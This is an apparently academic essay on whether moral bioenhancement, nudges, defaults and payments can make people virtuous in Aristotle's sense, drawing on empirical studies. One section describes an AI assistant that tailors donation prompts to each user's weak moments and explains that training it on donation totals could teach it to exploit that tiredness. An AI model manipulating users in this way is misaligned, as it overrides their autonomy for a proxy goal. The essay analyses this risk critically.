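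Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, develops another, Aristotelian defence of Harris. On this reading, the virtuous activity that makes up a flourishing life has to make a difference to the world. Elena's father will survive whatever she decides, so her decision makes no difference. Pugh is not convinced. One can hold that Elena needs control only over whether she or the machine brings about the outcome, and she has that control. Other people's crimes can also take away the external goods that flourishing needs, so the machine may protect the conditions for virtue as well as restrict its exercise.

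Harris also objects that nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that whatever a murderer learns is not worth a life. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who tells of parents tormenting their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who similarly warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom". These are strong arguments for building the machine, if it could be built. They don't show that it would make Martin virtuous, and Persson and Savulescu never say that it would.

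### Knowing that the machine is there

Elena's case is simplest if she has never heard of the machine. In the original story, people learn that the machine exists but not how often it acts. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that this knowledge affects whether they deserve praise. In our world, people who refrain from a terrible act normally earn praise because they are aware that they could have done it, but people who know about the machine lack that awareness.

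Aristotle's account of choice supports this worry better than Harris's slogan does. He says that nobody deliberates about what they cannot bring about. If Elena knows that murder has become impossible, she can't seriously deliberate about the pills, and without deliberating she can't choose to put the bottle back. So a machine that never intervenes may leave her choice intact while the machine is secret, but remove that choice once she knows about it. She could still choose many other things, including whether to be kind to her father, but sparing his life would no longer be a virtuous act.

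People who knew about the machine would also struggle to judge themselves. Because its interventions feel like ordinary changes of heart, Elena could never be sure that putting the bottle back was her own decision. Young doubts that people in this world could justifiably praise themselves or one another for refraining from grave wrongs.

But the machine doesn't punish anyone, so Elena, unlike the greengrocer with her inspectors, gains nothing by behaving well before it has to act. The exception is a group Savulescu and Persson call freedom lovers. They want to be completely free, so they take extra courses and therapy to rid themselves of every bad intention, and the machine never has to intervene. At first this is conformity, because they are improving themselves to keep the machine out of their heads rather than because murder is wrong. They might come to care about other people along the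 way, as someone who first obeys a law out of fear might. The prospect of intervention would then have contributed to their virtue, even though the machine never intervened.

Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks the machine dominates even people it never interferes with, which makes them unfree. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being at another's mercy. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave, since the master could interfere at any moment. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to the machine, because the techniques that stop murderers could control everybody else as well. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's work but not change some of its rules, such as the ban on killing innocent people.

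Sparrow's objection about power is serious, but it doesn't settle whether Elena can act virtuously. Enslaving the Stoic philosopher Epictetus wronged him, but he could presumably still be honest for honesty's sake. Similarly, a machine could deprive people of political freedom and still leave them capable of virtue.

### The conditioned criminal

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, the state treats a violent young man called Alex with the Ludovico technique, a form of aversion therapy. Afterwards he becomes sick whenever he starts to form an intention to hurt someone, and he can't go through with it. The prison chaplain complains that the treatment has taken away Alex's ability to choose. Pugh, following the philosopher John McMillan, thinks the chaplain gets the facts wrong. Alex can still decide to attack people, but he has lost the ability to carry out the decision. A treatment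 that removed his choice would change his desires so that he never decided on violence.

If that is right, Alex keeps his bad motives and is further from virtue than the chaplain supposes. When he behaves peacefully to avoid nausea, he resembles Aristotle's soldiers with the ditch behind them. Ordinary software that blocks wrongdoing also leaves motives in place, since it can't read minds. A payment system can reject a forged invoice without changing the forger's intention. But unlike Martin, the forger knows that something stopped him, and he can ask himself whether it was right to.

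The philosopher Michael Hauskeller has used Alex to argue against moral enhancement in general. He holds that the ability to do wrong is part of a moral freedom that is valuable in itself, so making people unable to do wrong takes something important from them. John Danaher reconstructed and criticised this argument in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018). He suggests that moral freedom is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", something that affects the value of other things without being good on its own. On this view, a kind act is better when it is free, and a free assault is worse than one committed during a seizure.

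Danaher's suggestion explains a common reaction to Alex rather well. It seems wrong that his good behaviour after the treatment is worth so little as his own conduct, but few people think his earlier freedom to beat up strangers was a good thing that the state had to weigh against their injuries. A defender of Aristotle can accept both points, because the three conditions concern what makes good conduct virtuous and don't imply that vice has any value. Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement would take away moral freedom. Whether it would depends on how the enhancement works, since changing what people care about is very different from making them sick.

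### Changing dispositions

Savulescu and Persson give the example of John, a mathematics professor at Oxford who passes a beggar outside his college every day. She asks for fifty pence towards a bed for the night. He looks away, though he can easily afford it. Then he starts taking a drug that makes him more concerned about suffering and better at imagining it. He now notices her and gives her an apple, because he thinks she would spend money unwisely. Savulescu and Persson conclude that the drug has made John more virtuous and no less free.

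John certainly does better than Martin. He acts knowingly, he has thought about what to give, and he appears to care about the woman herself. It is less clear whether he has a settled character, because his concern might vanish when the prescription runs out. That may not matter much, since someone who needs glasses every day can still see well. A bigger problem is that he gave the woman an apple when she needed somewhere to sleep. The drug gave him sympathy, but not the practical wisdom to see what would help her.

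Real substances may also misdirect sympathy. Savulescu and Persson describe an experiment in which Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave volunteers either oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, or a placebo. The volunteers then considered dilemmas in which one person had to die to save several. Those given oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference in the placebo group.

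Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects to how people like John acquire their new feelings. The objection differs from Harris's, because Lara accepts that people can act freely without alternatives. Lara argues that an intervention in the brain makes the subject a "passive recipient", even if he consented to it. In education or cognitive therapy, people can think about the changes as they happen and accept or refuse each one. A drug that alters emotions directly doesn't let them do this. It may also produce a sudden break in how they understand their own lives, as some patients report after deep brain stimulation. Lara therefore prefers an AI assistant that helps users to reason.

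The obvious reply is that nobody chose their original temperament either. Some people are born warmer than others, and Savulescu and Persson note that we don't consider the naturally altruistic less free. John at least chose to take the pill that makes him sympathetic. If he had been born with that sympathy, he would have had no choice, yet no one would complain that he had received it passively.

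This reply succeeds against the claim that passively acquired feelings can never belong to virtuous acts. But Aristotle distinguishes natural virtue, the good dispositions people are born with, from virtue in the strict sense. He says natural virtue without understanding can do harm, just as a strong body moving without sight falls heavily. A drug could give a person a good disposition to start from, as being born kind does, but the person would still need experience and judgement, which is roughly what John lacked when he chose the apple.

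Sparrow still distinguishes the pill from nature. Nobody imposes a natural temperament on a person, whereas someone who drugs another person treats them as an object. A teacher, by contrast, has to be able to justify what they teach, and the pupil might answer back. Sparrow thinks this difference matters for freedom even if the lesson and the drug have identical effects on the brain. This is a strong objection to enhancing people without their consent, but it has little force in John's case because he took the drug himself.

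### Whether the improvement is worth less

Even a voluntary improvement might seem to deserve little credit if it came too easily. Critics of doping and study drugs argue that enhancers make achievements less valuable because the achievements then depend less on a person's own effort and ability. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same holds for becoming a better person. They imagine Alison and Beth, who both lose their tempers, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising until she is patient and honest. Beth can't be bothered, and takes a pill that gives her exactly the same beliefs, attitudes and dispositions.

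Gordon and colleagues accept that the objection plausibly applies to Beth, but they think her pill is a misleading model. The enhancers they consider realistic would assist moral learning without determining its result. For example, a drug might make the moral lessons of a Tolstoy novel more compelling, but the reader would still have to read it and think. Since any moral improvement would still come mostly from the person's own effort and ability, the argument's first premise would be false. They apply this reasoning to psychedelics, virtual reality and an AI that questions its users, assuming that these work roughly as their advocates hope, which remains an open question.

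A single case can involve both assisting and determining. Gordon and colleagues discuss someone with ADHD whose medication makes them less prone to violent anger. The person may deserve little credit for being calmer, but the calm lets them consider reasons they used to miss, and they can take credit for how they respond to those reasons. Gordon and colleagues also point out that even if help makes an improvement less valuable, it could still be worth having, since other people would otherwise have to put up with Alison for all the years she spent working on herself.

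Some evidence suggests that people share the intuition about effort. In a 2024 study by Lucas, Douglas and Faber, cited by Gordon and colleagues, participants gave less praise for good actions when the person had become better through a technology such as an implanted "moral pacemaker". The researchers attributed this mainly to the apparent lack of effort rather than to dislike of the technology. Gordon and colleagues note that the study tested only devices that act directly on people, so it doesn't show what participants would think of someone who took a drug and then read Tolstoy.

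On Aristotle's account, effort is a poor measure of virtue, since the temperate person enjoys abstaining. Alison may deserve more admiration for how she became honest, but that doesn't make her honest acts more virtuous than Beth's. If Beth has the same dispositions and acts for the same reasons, she meets the three conditions as fully as Alison does.

It is doubtful whether a pill could give Beth all of that. Aristotle says that young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes long experience. Alison knows when an apology will make things worse because some of her own apologies have done so. To match Alison's judgement, Beth would need the lessons of mistakes she never made. A drug that helped Alison learn more from her own mistakes would avoid this difficulty, as long as she still noticed them.

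## Nudges toward good conduct

The God Machine changes people's intentions and a drug changes their feelings, but a nudge changes only the presentation of their options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). By their definition, which Bansal and Varghese quote in *In Defence of Nudging from a Virtue Ethics Perspective* (2025), a nudge predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives, so payments and fines don't count. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option.

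Many nudges are defaults, the outcomes people get if they do nothing. Suppose an employer enrols all its staff in a scheme that takes five pounds from each person's monthly pay and gives it to a charity that digs wells. Anyone can leave by unticking a box on the payroll website.

*Nudging Virtue* (Iyer, 2017) uses green electricity to explain why defaults are effective. Customers may take the default as a recommendation, or mean to change it and never get round to it. They may also see switching away as a loss, or feel guilty about it. In two German communities where green electricity was the default, more than 90 per cent of customers used it, while less than 1 per cent of the German population did at the time.

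### What the default leaves out

Nadia never read the email about the scheme, so she doesn't know that she is giving to charity and fails Aristotle's first condition. Her colleague Tom read it and has been meaning to untick the box since March. He knows about his donations but hasn't chosen them. Neither of them is giving for the sake of people who need wells or showing a settled character. The default can therefore leave all three conditions unmet. Choice is the most likely to be missing, because the default relies largely on people not making a decision.

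A colleague who looks up the charity, thinks it does good work and leaves the box ticked has chosen to give, perhaps for the right reason. But she would also have given if she had never thought about it. As Iyer points out, a default can succeed whatever attitudes people have.

This makes a default gentler than a law but, in one respect, worse for virtue. The greengrocer who fears a fine has at least decided to give correct weight, though for a poor reason, whereas Nadia hasn't decided to give and has no reason for giving. In *Thriving by Design*, Hortal (2024) defends nudges by arguing that nudged people don't act against their will and always express their intentions. The first claim is roughly right, but the second is false of Nadia, who has no intentions about the scheme. Her freedom to opt out doesn't satisfy Aristotle's condition, which concerns what she did rather than what she could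 do.

The scheme also gives Nadia no practice in being generous. Aristotle's learners become generous by giving, but the payroll department makes Nadia's donations for her. After five years of deductions, she may never have parted with money for someone else's sake. A shop that asks customers to round up their bills for charity gives them more practice, since each customer has to say yes. Bansal and Varghese think such requests can teach generosity over time, though they warn that people who encounter them everywhere may give with less thought.

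### Nudges that train attention

Niker (2018), in *Policy-led Virtue Cultivation*, argues that some nudges can cultivate virtue, although nudges seem at first an unlikely way to do so. Niker distinguishes "automatic-behavioural" nudges from "discernment-developing" ones. Only the second kind can help educate a person's practical reason, which the other virtues also require.

Lines painted across a road are an example of an automatic-behavioural nudge. If the lines get closer together, drivers feel that they are speeding up, and they brake. They don't have to think about the children who live nearby, and there is little reason to expect them to drive more considerately on the next road.

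In *Nudges, norms and moral progress*, Ivanković and Kudlek (2025) suggest that photographs of destitute children, like those in Oxfam's appeals, can be nudges that develop discernment. Such a picture can show a comfortable person something she has managed not to think about. If she then begins to notice need where nobody has photographed it, she has gained part of practical wisdom. But Ivanković and Kudlek also note that people's compassion often fails to grow with the number of sufferers, and a picture of one child won't correct that. Someone may also donate just to relieve an unpleasant feeling, in which case the photograph has worked much like the lines on the road. Whether a nudge develops discernment therefore depends partly on how the person responds to it.

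Nadia's employer could do better by removing the default. The payroll website could describe what several charities did with last year's donations and ask each employee to pick one or none before continuing. Iyer calls this "active choosing" and prefers it to defaults because it requires people to use their judgement. But Iyer concedes that they may still choose badly or for the wrong reasons.

Active choosing can also be at least as effective as a default. Iyer reports an online experiment in which Simon Hedlin and Sunstein found that active choosing promoted green energy more than a green default did, particularly when green energy seemed more expensive. They suggested that being asked to choose made people feel guilty, while the default annoyed some people into opting out. However, the experiment prompted participants to consider whether the default was desirable, which probably removed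 much of the inertia that makes real defaults powerful.

### The case for virtue nudges

Hortal proposes a category of "virtue nudges", which make it easier to act virtuously, affect people's habits and encourage deliberation. These aims are hard to combine. Nudges often make an act easier by removing the need to think, and the habits that Hortal discusses include responses that a familiar setting triggers automatically. Automatic responses are a good way to get people to wash their hands, but a generous person has to notice who needs what. Hortal suggests adding something that makes people reflect, such as a cooling-off period, a pledge or a label that explains the nudge. Any improvement in character would then come mostly from the reflection. Proast similarly defended penalties as a way to make people consider reasons, but Hortal's proposal doesn't use penalties.

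Bansal and Varghese similarly distinguish "virtue-conducive" nudges from "virtue-neutral" ones, such as a setting that installs software updates automatically. A virtue-conducive nudge is open about what it is, gives people a chance to reflect, and builds good habits that last after the nudge ends. It is nearly true by definition that such a nudge would help people become virtuous. Bansal and Varghese still need to show that such nudges exist, and their examples are less convincing than their definition. They argue, for instance, that automatic enrolment in a pension teaches employees prudence and temperance, but an employee who never sees the money has no temptation to resist.

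Their example for honesty, a form that employees sign at the top rather than the bottom, is worse because it rests on a 2012 study that the journal has retracted. Hortal describes a later test in which researchers and a major Nordic insurance company tried three nudges on 5,704 customers: asking them to sign a statement, telling them what other people do, and appealing to solidarity. Alone or combined, the nudges did not significantly reduce signs of fraud in claims, although customers did describe their losses in more detail. In another study that Hortal cites, messages about honesty had no significant effect, and some participants misremembered them in ways that justified cheating.

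Ivanković and Kudlek ask whether nudges that benefit other people are compatible with moral progress. Their standard is more modest, requiring only that a nudge improve conduct without making anyone's moral reasoning worse. To meet it, a nudge should be easy to resist, not obscure the moral reasons for the act, and save people mental effort that they can use elsewhere.

On one view, complying with a moral reason means acting because of it, rather than merely conforming to it, and compliance can be "distant". For example, someone may believe that she should do more about poverty, know that she tends to put it off, and sign up for a nudge that gets her to act. She won't think about her reason every time, but it still explains what she does.

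This is the best argument that a default can be compatible with virtue. If Nadia had set up the monthly deduction herself, the payments would result from her own deliberation and nobody would have imposed them. Aristotle doesn't require people to deliberate afresh each time. He even says that staying calm in a sudden alarm shows more courage than facing a danger one has foreseen, because it owes more to character and less to preparation.

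Ivanković and Kudlek make a related point, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz. Most of us never think about the reasons against murder, because it never occurs to us to kill anyone, and Raz finds this more admirable than considering the reasons and deciding not to. Ivanković and Kudlek suggest that good acts might likewise be better when they are second nature. That seems right when a person's character makes thought unnecessary. In the payroll scheme, however, the deduction does this, and if Nadia changed jobs she would be no more generous than she was before the scheme.

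They concede part of this, writing that it would be odd to count a default as anyone's progress when people do nothing and appreciate the moral reasons little, or less than before. To the broader worry that nudges bypass reasoning, they reply that people were already subject to biases, and a nudge takes them no further from moral reasoning than those biases did. If so, a nudge may do no harm to character, which is enough for their purposes, but Hortal needs nudges to do character some good.

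### Training skills instead

Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, object that nudging treats human judgement as a collection of flaws that somebody else must correct or exploit. They prefer "boosts", interventions that improve the skills people need to make informed choices in line with their own goals. One boost teaches people to understand medical tests by converting percentages into numbers of patients. Another teaches them to judge an unfamiliar website as professional fact checkers do, by looking up what others say about it instead of studying the site itself.

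A boost for Nadia might be a short lesson on comparing what different charities achieve with the same money. It would work only if she took part, she would keep the skill afterwards, and she could use it to conclude that her employer had picked the wrong charity. Such a boost doesn't impose anything. Hertwig and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that when an intervention leaves people without a sense of agency, its effects may fade or backfire.

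But a skill is not a virtue. Cleverness, in Aristotle's sense, is the ability to find the means to any goal, and he praises it only when the goal is noble. Someone who learns to read statistics can use them to choose a charity or to mislead donors. Boosts can supply some of the knowledge and judgement that a generous person needs, but most don't change what people care about.

The boundary between boosts and nudges is also not sharp. Hertwig and colleagues classify an app that makes people wait before opening social media as a boost. The delay works like a nudge, but the app differs from one because people install it themselves, for their own reasons, as Nadia would if she set up her own deduction.

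### Whether nudged generosity lasts

Most research on charitable giving looks at a single request for money, as Lorko, Servatka and Slonim note, so it can't show whether a nudge changes what people do later. Heger and Slonim (2022) tested this in *Altruism Begets Altruism*. They recruited American workers through an online platform and gave each of them either a dollar or a donation of $1.50 to the charity CARE. In an earlier exercise, the typical participant had valued the two equally.

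Participants first listed three ways they or the charity might spend the money and answered unrelated questions. They could then keep what they had or swap it for the alternative. Those who started with the donation were twice as likely to donate. Later, everyone divided a new sum between themselves and a different charity, Save the Children, with no default.

Heger and Slonim estimated the effect of having given by essentially comparing the two groups' later giving and scaling up the difference to account for people whose choice the default hadn't changed. In an invented example, if the default produced 30 extra donors per hundred people in the first round and 12 extra in the second, the estimated effect of giving the first time would be 12 divided by 30, or 40 percentage points. Their actual estimate was also an increase of 40 points, which tripled the likelihood of giving. When they repeated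 the experiment with 673 people and a week between the two decisions, the increase was 33 points.

Other participants were assigned the dollar or the donation with no chance to swap. Those who had to donate were no more likely to give later than those who had to keep the money. This supports the view that imposed acts don't build character, at least in the short run. It also fits Hampson's suggestion that people learn something from virtuous acts only by doing them.

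The result supports the payroll scheme much less. Participants knew about the default, had written about it, and had to answer a direct question before the donation went through. Nadia did none of this, so she is closer to the people who had no choice. The experiment supports defaults that make people decide, which are not the defaults that gain the most from people's inertia.

It is also unclear why people gave again. Heger and Slonim rely on the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people infer what they are like from their own past choices. A participant who has donated may conclude that she is generous and act accordingly. This could be how generosity begins, or she might be protecting a flattering picture of herself. In the version with a week's delay, the researchers also reminded participants whether they had donated. A week is also too short to test for a settled character, especially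 with at most two dollars at stake for the charity.

The effect was largest, at 83 points, among people who had donated fewer than four times in the past year, which should encourage defenders of nudging. Sanderse's view that habituation is particularly useful to people who are already virtuous suggests the opposite result. The exact figure deserves some caution because it implies that nearly everyone in this group who gave because of the default gave again.

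Critics of nudging also worry about the reverse effect, in which people who have done one good deed feel entitled to skip the next. Ghesla et al. (2019), in *Nudge for good*, tested weak and strong defaults in a laboratory experiment and found that neither had an adverse effect on later behaviour. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that defaults improve people's character.

There is less evidence that good conduct spreads to other virtues. Heger and Slonim describe a 2012 experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, in which people assigned to make a donation at their own expense later behaved more honestly than people whose assigned donation cost them nothing. Neither group chose to donate, so choice may matter less than the results on giving suggest. The best evidence they cite for effects over decades is a study by Jonathan Meer, who used the performance of college sports teams as a source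 of chance variation in young graduates' donations. He found that giving when young led graduates to give more twenty years after graduation, so donating seems to have become a lasting habit even though a winning team is a poor reason to support a university.

Studies can't settle whether a nudge's effects would outlast it if the nudge continues throughout. An American energy company sent households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', and added a smiley face for those who used less. According to Iyer, the letters cut consumption by about 2 per cent on average, and the effect held steady or grew over two years, but the letters kept coming all that time. Nobody knows how many households were thinking about the climate and how many just wanted to do better than their neighbours.

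### Waldron's charge and Sher's reply

Even a nudge that improved people might wrong them. Jeremy Waldron, who agreed with Proast about what force can do to belief, objected in 1989 to governments using incentives to steer citizens toward better lives. He wrote that changing someone's options or payoffs can be manipulation, and that doing it on purpose is also insulting because it treats the person as "someone incapable of making independent moral decisions on the merits of the case".

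This charge fits subsidies better than nudges, which by definition barely change payoffs. But a default doesn't rely on the merits of the case either, since Tom stays in the scheme because a box was ticked, not because people need wells. Waldron later objected to nudges in particular, and Iyer cites his concern that they don't help anyone become a "better chooser".

The philosopher George Sher replied to the charge of manipulation in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his argument in its entry on perfectionism, the view that governments may promote good ways of living. No government can avoid giving citizens incentives or shaping their preferences by nonrational means, because even policies with other purposes have these effects. If the influence exists anyway, a government doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy further merely by producing it intentionally. According to the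 entry, a well-designed measure could even protect autonomy by counteracting other pressures that stop people from responding to reasons.

Sher's reply defeats the claim that all nonrational influence is manipulation, but it doesn't show that all such influence is equally innocent. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse someone who shoves. Sher could fairly say that a shove moves you no farther than a bump of the same force. In practice, though, people who intend to move you push harder and choose the direction.

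Nudges are also still insulting, since the insult comes from the intention, not the effect. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that other people will always influence how we live, but that this influence should come from millions of free decisions, not from a majority imposing its view. Perfectionists answer that it is no insult to assume that people sometimes make mistakes. This answer works well for Tom, who would admit that he forgets things, but less well if his employer thinks he cares about the wrong things and needs steering toward better ones.

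### Prompts that adapt to one person

An AI system could replace the payroll default with prompts adapted to each employee. It might learn that Nadia ignores statistics, often gives after seeing a photograph, and rarely refuses anything late on a Sunday. Sher's reply covers part of what such a system does. An assistant has to order and word the options somehow, and it will inevitably treat users somewhat differently because it responds to what each one writes.

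Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify adding influence that a company could easily avoid. The company doesn't have to record which prompts Nadia gives in to and send her more of them. It could show everyone the same page, or not mention charity at all.

An adaptive system's prompts may not count as nudges. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy to avoid, and Ivanković and Kudlek require it to be easy to resist. A fixed default influences some people and leaves the rest alone, whereas an adaptive system can keep trying new prompts on everyone who has refused. Most people might find the Sunday photograph easy to ignore, but the system sends it to Nadia because she finds it hard to ignore.

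Personal prompts are also harder to discuss. Employees who share a default can talk about it together, ask why the company chose that charity and demand a change. Ivanković and Kudlek point out that whether people know the reasons behind a nudge often depends on how publicly others discuss those reasons. If every employee sees something different, each has to work out alone what the system is doing.

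Personalisation isn't wrong in itself. An assistant could use the same information to wait until Monday morning, when Nadia is rested, and remind her of something she once said she cared about. That would protect her autonomy against other pressures. Much depends on what the developers reward. If the Sunday photograph gets 60% of employees to donate and a Monday account of what the wells achieved gets 30%, a system trained to increase donations will learn to use the photograph, even if nobody at the company meant to exploit anyone's tiredness.

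To get the system to select Monday's message, the developers would have to measure something else, such as whether employees still approve of their gifts a month later, or whether they give when nothing prompts them. The second measure is closer to virtue. Heger and Slonim could wait a week and then ask people to give without a default, but an assistant on Nadia's phone would have to stop prompting her long enough to reveal what she does on her own, and the charity would lose whatever the prompts would have led her to give in the meantime.

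## Paying and rewarding people for good conduct

Payments aren't nudges, but they also leave people free to refuse. Suppose Owen drives an elderly neighbour to the hospital every Thursday, and the council starts paying volunteer drivers five pounds a trip. He still has to decide to go, so the council isn't imposing the drive on him. But the payment may change why he goes, and Aristotle's conditions for acting virtuously require him to choose the act for its own sake.

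The money need not change Owen's reason for driving. He could accept the five pounds and still drive for his neighbour's sake, just as doctors take salaries and care about their patients. Or he could start to see the trip as a badly paid job and give it up when the council ends the scheme. That would be crowding out, in which an external reward weakens a person's own motive. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025) reports an experiment on giving and defines crowding out as "the reduction in intrinsic motivation to donate due to private incentives". Intrinsic motivation often means enjoyment or interest, but Underhill, in *Money That Costs Too Much*, also lists professionalism and civic duty among the motives that legal scholars fear payments will undermine.

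One explanation of crowding out relies on Bem's theory that people infer what they are like from what they do. If Owen is paid five pounds to drive, he may conclude that he drives for the money. Another explanation is that the payment makes him see the driving as a service rather than a favour.

Rewards could not make people virtuous if they always crowded out people's own motives. But if they rarely did, a reward might work the way Aristotle thought laws could, by getting people to start acting well for a poor reason and later do so for a better one.

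### Fines at day-care centres in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock. When parents were late, a teacher had to wait with their children, and the contract set no penalty. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents ten shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned fifteen to twenty shekels an hour at the time.

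The six centres that introduced a fine averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before it and 16 while it was in force. After they abolished it in the seventeenth week, the number did not fall back, and it averaged almost 19 over the last four weeks. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have thought at first that the teacher was being kind and that they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once there was a charge, they treated her time as something they could buy, and kept doing so when the price dropped to zero. The other explanation assumes that parents were selfish all along. They had been afraid that the centre might do something drastic, such as excluding their child, if they were late too often, and the fine showed them that the penalty was only ten shekels.

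Only the first explanation involves crowding out. On the second, parents had been arriving on time out of fear rather than a moral motive, and they lost that fear. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot rule out either explanation, and their data probably could not have settled the question, because they counted late pick-ups and did not ask parents for their reasons. The experiment therefore does not prove that money drives out morals, though people often cite it as proof. Later researchers have not always reproduced the rise in bad behaviour.

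Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to separate the possible explanations. Participants accepted money to do a task. If they failed to do it, they kept the money but a partner had to do extra work. Depending on their group, they faced no fine for this, a low fine, or a fine in proportion to the extra work, and the fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made selfish participants more likely to do the work and public-spirited participants less likely. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, public-spirited participants became more likely to do their share.

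This is better evidence of crowding out than the Haifa study, but it also makes crowding out look less like moral decay. A participant who skips the work and compensates her partner may still care about treating him fairly, and think that she has. She can't think so when the money goes to the experimenter. In Haifa the fines went to the owner of the centre, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra. A parent who felt that he had paid the teacher for her time was mistaken, but he may have misjudged what he owed her rather than been indifferent to her.

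### Rewards and interest

Psychologists usually test crowding out with a task that people enjoy, such as a puzzle. They reward some participants for doing it, then stop the rewards and watch who carries on when free to do something else. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 experiments on rewards and motivation. Rewards for taking part reduced this free-choice activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 puts the average rewarded participant below about two-thirds of the unrewarded ones. Rewards had a smaller effect on how interesting people said the task was, lowering ratings by 0.15 standard deviations for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Positive feedback, by contrast, increased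 motivation.

These figures started an argument, mostly about how common the harm from rewards is and whether teachers should worry about it. A 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found that the harm was limited and easy to prevent in practice. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, subtitled "The myth continues".

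The experiments study interest in a task, which is not the motive that Aristotle had in mind for virtue. Someone can love puzzles without thinking them noble, and can sit with a dying friend because it is right, without finding it interesting. A prize may well make a puzzle feel like work, but it doesn't follow that five pounds would make Owen care less about his neighbour. The experiments are still somewhat relevant to character, because Aristotle's virtuous person enjoys acting well, and a reward that spoiled this enjoyment would remove the outward sign of virtue. But they can't show whether being paid would stop Owen thinking that his neighbour needs the lift.

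### Payments that start a habit

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, found that paying people to exercise could create a habit that continued after the payments ended. Their first study gave 120 University of Chicago students a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. They paid two-thirds of the students $25 to visit the gym once, and promised half of those another $100 for eight more visits in the next four weeks. In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the students who had been offered the $100 averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the study. Students who weren't paid to exercise continued to average just under 0.6.

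The second study, at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether students exercised more simply because they had more money. Everyone could earn $175 for attending three meetings, but only one group also had to visit the gym eight times to get it. That group's weekly gym visits rose from 0.52 to 1.46, while the control group's rose from 0.81 to 1.10. The gym group's weight and waist measurements also improved relative to the control group's, so the students probably exercised on their visits rather than just swiping in.

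The whole gain came from students who had rarely gone before. In San Diego, 26 of the 49 such students in the eight-visit group became regulars, going at least once a week. The eleven students in that group who were already regulars went slightly less afterwards (1.71 visits a week, down from 1.90), while regulars in the control group went slightly more. The result is weak because the sample is so small, but it makes sense, since a payment can only displace a reason that a person already has. Fines likewise discouraged the people who already cared about their partners in Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment. On this evidence, the council should worry more about paying Owen than about paying someone who has never driven a neighbour anywhere.

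Such habits may not last. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley with people who said they didn't exercise regularly at a gym. Everyone got $25 for one visit, and half could earn $100 by going twice a week for a month. The payment raised later attendance by 0.188 visits a week, or about one extra visit every five weeks. Most of that increase disappeared over the four-week winter break, so it was hardly evidence of a settled character. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, found a similar pattern at a Fortune 500 company. Workers responded strongly to payments for using the gym, but the long-run effects were "modest, at best".

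Acland and Levy also asked participants to predict how often they would go to the gym. Participants overestimated their attendance by a factor of 2.5 to 5.5 before the month of payments and by a factor of 2 to 4 afterwards. Asking people whether a reward scheme has changed them may therefore be a poor way to test it.

None of these researchers could tell why people kept exercising. Some may have come to enjoy it, as Burnyeat thinks learners come to enjoy just acts, and others may have made friends at the gym or found a convenient hour. Exercise also mainly benefits the person who does it. The gym habit shows that people can keep repeating an act after the reward ends, as Aristotle's account of habituation requires, but it doesn't show that someone paid to be fair would come to care about fairness.

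### Payments for giving blood

Giving blood is closer to virtue, because donors undergo some discomfort for the sake of strangers. *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011) reports a trial with nearly 100,000 people, run with the American Red Cross. The researchers offered some people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for donating. Those who got an offer were more likely to give blood, and larger cards had a larger effect.

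Not all of these were extra donations. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), which also draws on records of nearly 14,000 Red Cross blood drives, Lacetera and colleagues found that many donors had switched to drives offering rewards from neighbouring drives that offered none. The rewards did not increase the share of donors who were ineligible to give. Donations in the trial still rose overall after the researchers accounted for people who switched drives or changed when they gave.

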